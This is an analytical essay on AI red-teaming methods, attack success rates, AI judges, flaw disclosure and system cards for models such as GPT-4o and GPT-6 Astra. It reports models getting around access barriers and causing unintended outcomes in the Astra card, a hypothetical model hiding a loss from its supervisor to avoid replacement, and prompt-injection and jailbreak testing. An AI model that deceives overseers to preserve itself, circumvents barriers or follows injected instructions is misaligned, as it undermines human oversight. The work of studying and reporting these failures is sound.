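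The paper is weak evidence of how well the approach works. Several of the people who wrote it work for Humane Intelligence or the Singapore agency, and the paper gives no figures for how many flaws participants found or how many the developers fixed. Its claim that most countries developing AI could copy the approach rests on trials that ran for a few weeks at most, and the open American contest attracted about a fifth as many people as DEF CON.

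*Red teaming with faith leaders* (Lutz and Weyl, 2026) describes a much smaller exercise, in which 11 Christian, Jewish and Muslim faith leaders attacked ChatGPT-5. Lutz and Weyl combined this workshop with a computational audit of the model. Companies had already begun to consult mental health professionals about emotional harm, but Lutz and Weyl point out that in a crisis most people in the world turn to community support other than psychology, often to a religious leader. People now ask chatbots for spiritual guidance too, and some cases of religious psychosis have emerged.

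The faith leaders found vulnerabilities that affected communities as well as individuals, and Lutz and Weyl argue that these call for different remedies. Suppose a chatbot comforts a bereaved man so well that he stops going to his mosque. A psychologist reading the conversation might find nothing wrong, while an imam might worry about the man's isolation and the congregation that lost him. Eleven leaders from three related traditions can show that such concerns exist, but not how common the harms are or what a Buddhist or Hindu leader would have found.

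### What wider participation adds

The main argument for inviting the public is that people notice harms specialists miss, and there is some evidence for it. "GNAReddy", a community college student at DEF CON, asked a model about her small hometown in India and got a general answer with no real information. In Adversarial Nibbler, a 2023 contest to test image generators, participants looked for innocent prompts that produced unsafe pictures. A request for people eating fried chicken and watermelon produced racist stereotypes of Black people. A tester imagining a malicious hacker would be unlikely to try that prompt.

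These examples show that ordinary people can find such failures, but not that company testers would have missed them. An engineer could have guessed that a model knows little about small towns in India. To find out, researchers could give a professional team and a public team the same models for the same number of hours, then count the serious flaws that only one team found. The public might do worse in some fields. Anthropic says that community exercises tend to find a wide range of general harms but not to give a clear account of the threat in high-risk areas.

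Critics of these events worry more about what happens to the findings. Singh and colleagues argue that public red-teaming reflects an imbalance of power, because people can evaluate a model that a company has already built but have no role in shaping one still in development. They compare the exercises to the report buttons on social media, which reduce a complicated complaint to a category. Developers can reply that a model is never really finished and that public prompts help train the next one. That is a fair reply about data, but adding prompts to a training set doesn't let people object to a company offering a product at all.

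Organizers also defend the events as education, and some participants agree. GNAReddy said many of her fellow students planned to work on generative AI when they returned to college. "Amari", another student at DEF CON, wanted more people in the Black community to know about the technology so that they wouldn't fall behind. "Gavin", a security specialist, thought that people who had made a chatbot say whatever they wanted would be less inclined to trust it. These are real benefits even if no company changes anything, but a company that changes nothing can't also count the event as evidence that its model is safe.

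A member of the public can sometimes force a change alone. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt relied on Air Canada's chatbot when he bought flights. It had suggested that he could claim the airline's bereavement fare afterwards. The airline refused him a partial refund, and in February 2024 a British Columbia tribunal held it liable for negligent misrepresentation. Singh and colleagues use the case to explain their idea of a reasonable expectation of safety. They would ask whether a person used the system as its rules allowed, and whether other people think that person was entitled to rely on it. Moffatt had no special skill at attacking chatbots, but he could take his complaint to a tribunal with the power to make the company pay.

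Organizers of public tests have no such authority, but they could bargain for a little before the event, while companies still want to take part. They could let participants write some of the challenges and ask each company to promise a public reply to the most common findings by a fixed date. The reply could tell participants whether the company had fixed a flaw, couldn't fix it or didn't consider it a flaw.

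## What counts as a finding?

A red-teamer plays a woman with a history of eating disorders and asks a chatbot how to eat less. The chatbot replies that it can't give diet advice to someone with her history. Two sentences later it lists a week of meals with dangerously little food. The tester's colleagues may still disagree about whether this is a finding. They have to decide what kind of harm it is, who should judge it, how many times the chatbot has to do it, how serious it is, and whether anyone can make it happen again.

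People settle many of these questions before the test starts, when they choose the prompts and the scoring method. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues studied those choices in interviews with 22 people who make or use red-teaming datasets.

### The people behind the datasets

The researchers searched Hugging Face and Papers with Code, two sites where people share data and code, and listed 107 people who had worked on suitable projects. They ranked these people by downloads, citations and similar measures, then invited 76, starting at the top. Of the 22 who accepted, twelve had made a dataset from scratch and ten had reused somebody else's.

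Fifteen of the participants were PhD students, and one was still in high school. All had a background in computer science, and they worked in eight countries. Only three of the 16 industry practitioners invited agreed to take part, so the study is much better evidence about academic datasets than about the private test sets that companies build. Academia and industry do overlap, since 34 of the 107 projects on the original list were collaborations between universities and companies.

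Twenty of the 22 participants saw red-teaming as a search for failures. One PhD student called it "a very hard exploration problem", because a prompt can be any combination of text and nobody can try them all. These 20 participants cared about the attack success rate and how much of the space of prompts they had covered. Some also wanted their successful prompts to differ by more than a few words. The other two saw red-teaming as classifying bad content, such as hate speech or answers that contradict each other. They used definitions of harm fixed in advance and measured how well their results matched the labels.

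Someone searching for failures would welcome a prompt that got the chatbot to produce the starvation menu and would start looking for different prompts that also worked. Someone classifying content would first ask whether the chatbot's answer met the definition of harmful.

Alvarado Garcia and colleagues trace the split to participants' training. They say the search view comes from reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, and the classification view from language processing. This can't be the whole explanation, because 14 participants described themselves as experts in language models or language processing, but only two took the classification view.

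Nineteen participants focused on single-turn prompts, in which the tester sends one message and scores one reply. A real dieter might mention her illness at the start of a long conversation and ask about lunch an hour later. She might also ask for a slightly smaller lunch ten times in a row, without any single reply looking alarming. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite Singhania and colleagues, who found certain models 71% more vulnerable after a five-turn exchange in English.

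### Which harm is it?

The starvation menu could count as self-harm or as bad medical advice. If the team's list of harms has neither category, the menu may not count as a finding.

People who reuse a dataset usually adopt its categories too. A PhD student who sampled prompts from the AdvBench dataset mostly chose ones about illegal acts because he thought fake news about celebrities was less severe. He had ranked the harms before any model had answered. Another student deleted 100 copyright prompts from the HarmBench dataset because its labels didn't match his own understanding of copyright. He was unusual, as most people in the study rarely challenged the definitions they inherited.

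People who build their own lists make similar choices. A research scientist in Israel said his team kept only the stigmas that looked reasonable to them and to people living in the United States. One participant fixed 22 categories in advance, which makes a test systematic but leaves no room for unexpected problems. Another read users' real conversations with a chatbot and then sorted them into six types of risk. That can catch unexpected problems, but the results depend more on who does the sorting.

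Differences in law and culture make it harder to decide what counts as a finding. One researcher working abroad couldn't decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law in his home country differed from the law where he worked. None of the 22 participants had worked with an expert from outside computer science on red-teaming, so in most of their projects no dietitian would have checked a menu, for example.

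Some prompts on published lists of harmful requests are hardly harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reexamined part of a set of 160 prompts that Chu and colleagues wrote to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. One prompt in the adult-content category asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Chu and colleagues also reported attack success rates above 80% for political activities on two OpenAI models, despite OpenAI's ban on such uses. Chouldechova and her co-authors, who all work at Microsoft, compared the ten political prompts with the policy that was probably in force at the time. They judged that complying would clearly break the policy in one case, might break it in seven, and would not break it in two. Many of the prompts asked whether the model could do something. When asked whether it could write proposals for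 a candidate, Llama 3 asked for more details. A model that followed the policy could still get a high attack success rate on this list.

### Who decides that the answer is harmful?

There are usually too many answers for people to read and mark. One participant in the interview study had helped run a competition that produced more than two million chats. Researchers commonly mark answers with an AI judge, which is a language model that labels each one harmful or harmless, or with a simpler program that looks for certain words.

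The answer to the dieter is hard to mark by any method. A program that looks for refusals would find one in the first sentence, and a person in a hurry might stop reading there. Participants told Alvarado Garcia and colleagues about answers like this, in which the model refuses and then helps anyway. Participants also struggled with useless answers, such as fictional instructions for a weapon. Some of these engage with a terrible request but would not help anyone carry it out.

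Most participants trusted people more than programs, and eight had people check at least some of the answers. Few had particular criteria for choosing the checkers. One participant used crowd workers and worried that they would rush to earn credits. Another described his checkers as well educated, with a good understanding of English. Some knowledge of eating disorders would help them more in judging the starvation menu.

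*SARSteer* (2025), a paper on protecting AI models that process audio, compares an AI judge's safety ratings with people's. The people rated 500 answers without knowing which model had produced them or what the judge had decided. They agreed with the judge on 454, or about 91%. The judge marked 43 answers as unsafe that people considered safe, and it missed only three that people considered unsafe. Overall, the judge rated 45% of the answers unsafe, and the people rated 37% unsafe.

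*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found less encouraging results when it compared AI judges with human labels. The judges became less reliable when the attacks or the models under attack changed. For one model, individual judges' scores had no consistent connection with human ratings. Both findings can be true, because a judge may do well on the kind of answer its users have checked and badly on answers from a different model. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate agreement between AI judges, so it reports its results under several of them.

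Changing the judge can even change which of two models a customer would consider safer. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study in which a rule-based judge gave an attack success rate of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

### How many tries?

Because a chatbot's answers vary, the tester has to decide how many times to ask each question. Suppose the chatbot gives the dieter the starvation menu 2% of the time. The chance that it behaves well on all of 50 independent tries is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one bad answer is about 64%. That chance would be about 18% with ten tries and 98% with 200.

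A tester could report this chatbot's attack success rate as either 2% or 64%. The lower figure is for a user who asks once, and the higher is for a user who keeps asking. A team should choose which to report based on its threat model, which might concern determined attackers or ordinary dieters. Even the 2% rate isn't necessarily reassuring, because if 10,000 people with this woman's history each ask once, about 200 of them will get the menu.

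The calculation assumes that the tries are independent and that each has the same chance of producing the menu. Suppose instead that 2% is an average over 50 differently worded requests, one of which always gets the menu while the others never do. Repeating every request 50 times would still get the menu for only 2% of the requests.

Some published comparisons give one attack method many tries and another only one. In an example that Chouldechova and colleagues examined, researchers reported that their new method succeeded 89% of the time, against 31% for a rival. For each harmful request, they had picked the most promising of 392 answers from their own method but taken a single answer from the rival. If each try has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 tries will succeed 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical study that reports two-year survival for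 a new treatment and three-year survival for the old one. The new method may well be better, but this comparison can't establish that.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together allow a meaningful comparison of rates. The rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare, which the survival figures do not, and the test must measure those quantities accurately. A badly chosen list of prompts or an unreliable judge can make the rates inaccurate even when two teams follow identical procedures.

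To show how a judge can mislead, they imagine two systems that give harmful answers exactly half the time. The judge is right about 80% of the answers from each system, but it makes different mistakes on each. For 1,000 answers per system, their example works out like this:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are really harmful | 500 | 500 |
| Harmful answers the judge catches | 380 | 450 |
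| Harmless answers the judge wrongly flags | 80 | 150 |
| Measured attack success rate | 46% | 60% |

System B looks much less safe than System A, although the two are equally safe. The measured rate is the true rate times the share of harmful answers the judge catches (its catch rate), plus the share of answers that are harmless times the fraction of those it wrongly flags (its false alarm rate). Anyone who knows the judge's catch rate and false alarm rate for a system can find the system's true rate by subtracting the false alarm rate from the measured rate, then dividing by the gap between the catch rate and the false alarm rate. For System A, this is (46 − 16) / (76 − 16), or 50%. System B's true rate is also 50%.

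Judges make different mistakes on different systems. In one study, two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe answer for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

A company can also go wrong when it compares failure rates for different harms within one system. If a chatbot fails on 3% of its dieting prompts and 12% of its fraud prompts, it may be weaker on fraud, or the fraud prompts may be harder. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that developers have no agreed way of making prompt sets equally difficult. They would accept the comparison if both sets came from a fair sample of what users type.

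They do not object to red-teaming without rates. A single conversation can serve as what they call an "existence proof" that a failure can happen. The starvation menu proves that this chatbot can refuse a request and then grant it, however often it does so.

### From a bad answer to a recorded flaw

A single example of a flaw may not be enough for the company. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes a later DEF CON event at which a vendor panel judged reports of flaws and awarded bounties. Most submissions tried to get past the model's safeguards and draw out harmful answers. One security engineer first submitted single prompts that had each produced a harmful answer. After several discussions with the panel, he learned to show that the model failed systematically, and he won multiple $500 bounties.

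A policy researcher at the same event considered it unsafe to ask the model for legal advice. The panel responded by disclaiming that use in the model's documentation. After that, bad legal advice would presumably have been less likely to count as a flaw, even though the model had not changed.

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes a procedure for handling reports of flaws in AI models. The vendor first checks that the submitted prompts and answers support the claim. It then decides whether the problem falls within the model's scope and goes against its stated intent. It can ask for more data or reject the report on statistical grounds, such as a biased sample. The person who submitted the report can appeal to a panel of adjudicators.

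Suppose the tester submits the starvation menu. If she sends one transcript, the vendor can call it a fluke. If she sends all 50 tries, the vendor has to decide whether one failure in 50 breaks its promise. It could also reply that nobody should use the chatbot for diet advice. An appeal panel can check her statistics, but it would have more trouble with that reply if the documentation already included that warning.

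Testers have to judge severity separately, because an attack success rate counts a dangerous answer and a silly one equally. A healthy adult might laugh at a starvation menu, while someone close to relapsing into an eating disorder might follow it. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that their participants often assessed harm for people in general, without asking whether groups such as teenagers or older adults would be at risk. Two participants used what they regarded as standard methods of rating answers, including a three-level scale from earlier publications, but somebody still has to decide which level the menu belongs on. How often a failure must recur to count as a finding should also depend on its severity. One leak of a patient's medical file is serious even if nobody can get the model to do it again.

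Repeating a result can be difficult. Chouldechova and colleagues ran a model on settings that should have produced the same text every time, but its answers occasionally differed slightly. AI judges vary too. An undergraduate in the interview study said that one widely used judge could give different scores for the same prompt. Testers can't remove this variation, but they can save the exact conversation, the model version, the settings and the judge's score, so that anyone who later disputes a finding can look at the same evidence.

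### Making a speculative risk tangible

Researchers also test for dangers that are harder to recognize in a transcript than a starvation menu, such as an AI system acting against the people who run it. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a paper for the American Sociological Association's 2026 meeting, examines how a selection of technical safety experiments make speculative risks about rogue AI tangible. Its abstract lists behavioral signatures, microcosms, existence proofs and stress tests. Roughly, researchers look for a telltale pattern of behavior, build a small artificial setting where the behavior might appear, show that it can happen, or put the model under pressure to see whether it does.

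Suppose researchers give a model the accounts of an invented company and tell it that another system will replace it if losses continue. The model hides a loss from its supervisor. To call this a finding about rogue AI, the researchers must decide that hiding the loss is a sign of something more general and that the invented company is enough like a real one. A skeptic can say that the model was continuing a story about a desperate accountant. The researchers and the skeptic are making the judgment of similarity that Pinch described, which is harder here because there may be few real cases to compare with the experiment.

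The abstract describes AI safety as a "trading zone" between universities, companies, nonprofits and governments, and argues that such ambiguities are productive rather than signs of immaturity or deception. Gil Eyal, a Columbia University scholar who studies expertise, and Anna Thieser gave a talk on the same theme, with almost the same title, in March 2025. According to Stanford PACS's *Technology, Culture, and Power Speaker Series* (2025), they had analyzed 168 AI safety job postings, in which employers wanted both academic rigor and industry innovation, and independent thinkers who were also team players.

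This ambiguity helps explain how people with different employers and aims can work on the same experiments. An engineer and a government adviser can both find the experiment with the invented company interesting without agreeing on what it proves. The ambiguity is less useful to a manager deciding whether to release the model, because she needs to know in advance which behavior would count against it.

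### What safety papers rarely study

Few published AI safety papers study how a failure affects the people it might hurt. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to sort 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. It classified 2,182 as AI safety papers, including 422 mainly about red-teaming. Of the safety papers, 93.8% used automated metrics, but only 1.1% (about 24 papers) used human studies, 0.8% (about 17) drew on deployed systems, and 0.4% (about 9) included audits. Among the 4,226 papers on AI ethics, the corresponding shares were 10.5%, 4.8% and 4.9%.

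Silva and Oduro argue more broadly that the safety field defines harm in a way that leaves out Black people. Only eight of the 2,182 safety abstracts mentioned race, and none named Black communities. They acknowledge that this is partly because they classified most research on social bias as ethics rather than safety. So they also checked the wording of all 254 papers that focused on race, whatever their field, and found that only three described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety.

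The count has limits. Silva and Oduro left out workshops, preprints and company reports, and they defined safety narrowly, centering on misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. They also relied on an AI judge, much as red-teamers do. It read only titles and abstracts, so it would have missed a small human check described in the body of a paper. One of the two researchers reviewed the labels that a second model disputed and sided with the first model in 96 of 131 cases. Some individual labels must be wrong, but safety papers used these kinds of evidence between six and twelve times less often than ethics papers, and it would take a lot of mislabeling to close that gap.

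A typical safety paper could report that a chatbot gave 2% of dieters a harmful menu without studying whether anyone with an eating disorder would follow it.

### The case for an imperfect measure

The usual defense of the attack success rate is that a flawed measure can still show progress if everyone uses the same one. A student interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues chose a dataset because earlier publications had used it, so he could compare his results fairly with theirs. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 110 publications that criticize benchmarks, but still accepts that people use them to compare models, track progress and identify weaknesses, and that developers see them as cheap enough to run throughout development.

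This defense works in some settings. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high will still show whether a fever is falling. If a company tests two versions of its chatbot with the same prompts, number of tries and judge, and the rate falls from 9% to 4%, the chatbot has probably improved on those prompts.

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that standardizing the procedure is not enough, because the same test may score one model too high and another too low. For example, a new version of a model might write longer or more cautious answers that the judge marks differently. Developers can also train a model on the test itself, which raises its score without making it better at anything else. Eriksson and colleagues list this gaming among the flaws of benchmarks.

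Developers can reduce the problem with the judge by having people mark a few hundred answers from each version, as *SARSteer* did with its 500, and using the judge's error rates to correct the result. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and attack method, and defining success precisely. With these checks, the defense works well for one developer following its own model over time, but badly for a customer comparing rival companies' published rates if each company chose its own prompts, number of tries and judge.

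Another advantage of shared tests is that outsiders can correct them, which they can't do with a company's private list. Chouldechova and colleagues could recheck the ten political prompts because Chu and colleagues had made them public, and a student could throw out HarmBench's copyright prompts because he could read them.

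## How do test results become public documents?

Company staff condense months of testing into a system card, with a few pages on each risk. Outsiders can't see the company's private test prompts and usually have only the card to rely on, so they have to decide whether it is a fair summary without seeing what the company left out.

### From a label to a report

System cards grew out of the model card, which the computer scientist Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in a paper presented in January 2019. They wanted every trained model to come with a short, standardized document. According to *AI System Disclosures* (2024) by the NTIA, a US agency that advises on telecommunications policy, a model card covers the developer's intended uses, other foreseeable uses, the data, and the model's performance for different groups of people. The card for a face recognition system, for example,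 could give separate error rates for women and men.

A model card describes one model, but a product can contain many, so Meta introduced system cards in 2022. An early example explained how Instagram ranks the posts in a user's feed. In 2023 OpenAI used the same name for a document about GPT-4 that dealt mainly with the model's risks and what the company had done about them. Current system cards cover tests, safeguards, capabilities, risk ratings and the reasons for release, according to Samadi (2026) in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability*, an essay on the author's own website. Google DeepMind often calls documents of this kind model cards.

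Some developers wrote less about training data as they wrote more about safety. NTIA notes that Meta's card for its LLaMA language model gave the share of the data from each source. For LLaMA 2, Meta mentioned only a new mix of publicly available sources. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a long series of safety tests and has one sentence about the training data.

### The sections people left out

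Before ChatGPT, the usual problem with model cards was that developers hadn't finished them. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) found that 32,111 of the 74,970 models shared on Hugging Face by October 2022 had cards, and that these models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

The researchers used keyword-searching software to identify which of the recommended sections each card had. Developers had described the training in 74.3% of the cards, but only 17.4% had a section on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation. Only 2.0% covered environmental impact, and model-building software had written about 85% of those sections. Limitations and evaluation sections were more common among the 100 most popular models, at 39% and 47%. The published version, *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues,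 2024), also shows that the share of cards with a limitations section fell between 2020 and 2022.

A keyword search can miss a warning under an unusual heading. Individuals sharing a model as a hobby or for research also wrote many of the cards, and they did worse than organizations. But lack of time was a poor excuse, since one of the researchers, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote fuller cards for 42 popular models in about 40 minutes each.

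These figures are now out of date, and they never applied to companies like OpenAI or Anthropic, which write long sections. Readers of those sections have to look at how the company gets from the tests to its conclusion.

### How OpenAI arrived at "medium"

The short section on persuasion in OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) is a good example of how test results become public. GPT-4o could speak as well as write, and OpenAI wanted to know how well it could change people's political opinions. The section begins with the score, "medium". To check it, a reader has to follow five steps.

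To test text, OpenAI had people read articles by GPT-4o or talk to a GPT-4o chatbot about selected political topics, and compared the effect with that of articles by professional writers. To test speech, it measured changes in which party people would hypothetically support after they heard a recorded clip of the model or a person, or talked with one of them. More than 3,800 people took part, all in states where the Senate race was not competitive.

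Overall, the model's text was no more persuasive than text written by professionals, but it was more persuasive in three of twelve comparisons. The model's recorded clips shifted opinion 78% as much as human clips did, and its conversations shifted opinion 65% as much as conversations with a person. A week later, OpenAI measured an effect of 0.8% for the model's conversations and −0.72% for its clips.

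OpenAI doesn't explain in the section what counted as doing better. If a slightly higher average was enough, two equally persuasive writers would each win about half the comparisons, and three out of twelve would be a poor score. If OpenAI counted only wins that had a 5% chance of happening by luck, luck would produce three or more out of twelve only about 2% of the time, assuming the comparisons were independent. In that case the model really was better on some topics. For speech, OpenAI reported the immediate effects as a share of the human effect but gave the later ones without any human figure, so readers can't tell from the section how much of the effect lasted or whether a person's influence would have lasted longer.

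OpenAI rated speech low and wrote that text "marginally" crossed into medium, using thresholds it had registered beforehand. Registering thresholds stops a company from changing them after it has seen the results. But the section doesn't state the thresholds, so a reader can't see why three wins out of twelve were enough for a medium rating, or whether two would have been.

GPT-4o's persuasion score did not require a safeguard. Under its own rule, OpenAI could release a model rated low or medium, but a model rated high first needed safeguards that brought its rating down to medium. Red-teamers had raised a related worry after getting GPT-4o to repeat false information and conspiracy theories aloud. Some thought people might find these more convincing in an emotional voice. OpenAI responded by citing the persuasion scores, although the speech study had measured party preference, not belief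 in false claims.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommended rating GPT-4o borderline medium for persuasion and low for the other three risks. A model's overall rating was its highest single rating, so GPT-4o was rated medium overall. The web page for OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* described the persuasion score as "borderline medium". The Siasat Daily's headline, *Latest AI model poses 'medium risk' for political persuasion via text*, kept the restriction to text but left out "marginally", which appeared only in the article. By then the text version of GPT-4o had been public for about three months.

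Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, expects this to happen generally, because "medium" is easier to repeat than the conditions attached to it. Samadi also points out that the label doesn't show whether an effect is immediate or lasting, and that the evidence doesn't support the claim that GPT-4o is more persuasive than human writers. Still, Samadi considers the section relatively strong because a reader can follow the steps from the task to the label. This seems too generous, since Samadi's own list of what must stay visible includes the threshold rule, and without it a reader can't check "medium" or "marginally".

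In OpenAI's defense, it chose a higher risk rating than its average results suggested. But this caution affected the company little, because a medium rating did not delay release under its own rule.

### Two cards from 2026

OpenAI published the card for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, the day it began rolling out the model. In the card's main sections, OpenAI makes the following claims, mostly by comparing the model with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Alignment here means how closely a model's behavior matches what its developers and users intend.

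| Section | What OpenAI claims | Limit that OpenAI states |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment | It placed strict controls on Astra before its own staff could use it widely | It is still refining the controls |
| Model safety | Astra handles harmful requests at least as safely as Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones | The prompts are deliberately hard, so failure rates don't apply to ordinary use |
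| Robustness | Astra resists jailbreaks and hidden instructions better than earlier models | The jailbreak tests leave out the product's extra safeguards |
| Health | Astra answers clinicians' questions better | Long answers can earn higher scores, so OpenAI adjusts for length |
| Hallucinations | Astra makes fewer factual errors | The test uses conversations in which users had reported errors |
| Alignment | Astra oversteps its limits less often | Passing a test doesn't prove that Astra will respect every restriction |

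OpenAI's later framework, as Samadi describes it, tracks biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but not persuasion, so a direct comparison with the persuasion section isn't possible. Cybersecurity is the best substitute. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on August 7, states that test results and expert assessments meant the company could not rule out the "Critical" level for Astra. OpenAI promised more detail in the system card in *Path to Astra*. The card states that Astra has reached that level and that, with the right tools, it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It also lists OpenAI's responses, such as encrypting the model's files and monitoring all its tool use.

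This is a clear improvement on 2024 at the threshold and safeguard steps, because a reader learns roughly which ability crossed the threshold and what the company had to do in response.

The conclusions are still hard to judge, because five of the seven main points in OpenAI's safety overview compare Astra with earlier models, and a model can be much better than its predecessor and still not good enough. In one test, the model ran into a barrier, such as a message denying it access. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI adds that the situations were mostly low-stakes and that its other safeguards would plausibly stop many of these attempts. In simulated office work, with the default instructions on when to ask permission, Astra caused an unintended outcome 3.0% of the time and Sol 8.0%. OpenAI doesn't say in these sections what rate would have been too high.

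The card does include results that are less favorable to OpenAI. In the company's own tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts to redirect it with instructions hidden in other material. Gray Swan, an outside testing firm, found that an attacker given 15 attempts could succeed about 8.5% of the time, down from 27.0% for Sol. The two tests used different attacks and counted success differently, but a customer who saw only OpenAI's figure would be much more confident in Astra's resistance. OpenAI also admits that Astra's written reasoning has become harder to use for monitoring the model. But a card for a released model can't show how frank a company would be about one that was too dangerous to release.

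An online card can change after publication. Six days after publication, OpenAI added more about the limits of its alignment tests, including that seeing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable. It also removed a chart it thought was confusing. On September 22 it corrected health scores that had come from a misconfigured test. The change log records these edits but doesn't give the old scores. Samadi warns that cards on the web can make a company's earlier claims hard to cite or even find.

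Samadi also examines Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, another 2026 model. In one set of tests, attackers hid instructions in what the model saw while it operated a computer. With extended thinking, a setting that gives the model longer to reason, safeguards cut the success rate of a single attempt from 12.0% to 8.0%. But when attackers had 200 attempts at each goal, they achieved 42.9% of their goals without the safeguards and 50.0% with them. These percentages match six and seven out of 14, so the difference may be a single goal and mean nothing. Readers can question the result because Anthropic published it.

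Anthropic set out the steps for biological weapons more fully than OpenAI had for persuasion. It assigns models to AI Safety Levels, which determine the safeguards they need. Level 3 concerns models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use such weapons, and Level 4 concerns models that could substantially help a state program. Sonnet 4.6 scored above the threshold on all three Level 3 tests but below the threshold at which Anthropic could not have ruled out Level 4. The official in charge of Anthropic's scaling policy then decided that Level 3 safeguards were appropriate.

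But the tests were all automated. Anthropic left out expert red-teaming and trials with human participants because it did not consider Sonnet 4.6 notably more capable than another recent model, Claude Opus 4.6. The rating therefore depends partly on the company's judgment of earlier models, which is not apparent from the label "Level 3" alone.

### What red-teamers want in a report

Red-teamers are dissatisfied with how their field reports results. *Improving AI Red-Teaming by Systematizing Red-Teaming Reports*, which Ji and Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown's CSET presented at DEF CON 34 in 2026, draws on interviews with 17 practitioners. The researchers asked how testing practices affect reporting and what stops the field from agreeing on a standard. They found that a red team's organization and its threat model have the most influence on an exercise, which helps explain why reports differ so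 much.

The practitioners agreed that a report should include the threat model, details of the method, the harms that testers produced, and information that could help reduce those harms. The GPT-4o persuasion section meets half of this standard, because OpenAI described its method and results there but did not say who might use the model to sway opinion or propose a remedy. A campaign with a small budget and a government with thousands of fake accounts would raise different concerns, and 78% of a human's effect might be plenty for a government that could produce a million clips.

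*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* argues that reports should also include the instructions testers received. In its experiments, changing the kind of harm named in the instructions altered the results about as much as changing the model did. If a company finds few problems of a certain kind, it may be partly because it never asked anyone to look for them. For GPT-4o, OpenAI reported that it used more than 100 outside red-teamers, who spoke 45 languages between them. It also listed the kinds of harm they covered, but a list of topics is less informative than the instructions.

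Agreement among 17 practitioners doesn't show that better reports would make models safer. A company could also include all four items and choose flattering information for each. But the list would at least make omissions easier to notice.

### Which secrets critics accept

Companies can defend some omissions on security grounds. In the Astra card, OpenAI gives the share of known jailbreaks that the model refused but doesn't print the jailbreaks, and few critics would want it to. NTIA accepts that developers may have to share some information only with government and other trusted groups. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* similarly suggests that companies that can't publish their instructions describe the main features instead.

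The security argument doesn't justify everything companies leave out. For example, telling readers how persuasive an article must be to count as "medium" would not help anyone write a more persuasive one.

A second reason is legal exposure. Publishing a flaw creates evidence that the company knew about it, which could help someone who later sues. The tribunal that ruled against Air Canada found negligence, and a published warning about the chatbot's mistakes would presumably have weakened the airline's position. Fear of lawsuits can also make developers write more, though the additions may not be very informative. Liang and colleagues found that among the 100 most popular models, 89% of the limitations sections contained disclaimers, such as a statement that the model is not intended for production.

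Critics accept secrecy for security reasons more readily than secrecy for legal reasons. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) recommends that reports disclose contract terms and non-disclosure agreements, so that readers at least know when someone could not speak freely. Disclosing these restrictions would not give an outside evaluator the right to publish.

Critics don't accept a company's reputation as a reason to trust its report, because a company has the most to gain from hiding the results that readers most need. Staufer and colleagues point out that developers want favorable results and have strong incentives to influence how evaluators report them. This also hurts honest companies. NTIA observes that when each company reports in its own way, it is hard to tell whether a company is hiding something or doesn't know it.

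One person who writes evaluation reports told Staufer and colleagues that they leave out how evaluators were chosen and trained because they run out of time, or because they think the technical details are enough to prove quality.

### Audit Cards

Staufer and colleagues propose a standard checklist for the circumstances of a test, which they call an audit card. A developer could publish it separately or add it to a system card. It covers six subjects:

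- who did the testing, and what they know about the field
- what they tested, and when the result will go out of date
- how they tested it, and how to interpret the scores
- what access, computing power and time they had
- who chose and paid them, and any conflicts of interest
- who reviewed the work, and how outsiders can ask for corrections

Under each one, the testers would justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limits of the work.

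To see what current reports lacked, the researchers scored 20 of them, published between 2023 and early 2025 by developers and outside evaluators. A report got 2 for covering a subject thoroughly, 1 for covering it minimally and 0 for leaving it out. The average was 1.25 for what the testers had examined and 1.15 for how they had examined it, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for independence and payment. Only seven reports mentioned the testers' resources, and none gave conditions under which its results would expire. Scores also varied within companies, with Google's documents ranging from 0.56 to 1.44. The scores measured disclosure, not the quality of the testing, so a report that admitted it had had no review and explained why could get full marks for review.

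An audit card for GPT-4o would have required OpenAI to say who ran the persuasion study, how it chose the twelve comparisons, and why winning three of them mattered. OpenAI would also have had to say which changes to the model would make the result obsolete, which matters because the company keeps updating the product.

Governments and companies rarely ask for this information. Staufer and colleagues examined 21 laws, standards and company policies. Eight called for reports to disclose matters such as conflicts of interest, and two called for them to disclose the testers' access and resources. Some of the ten experts they interviewed said that policymakers have little time for evaluation reports and read them only in outline. A longer card wouldn't help those readers much without a good summary, and the summary would have the same problem as "medium".

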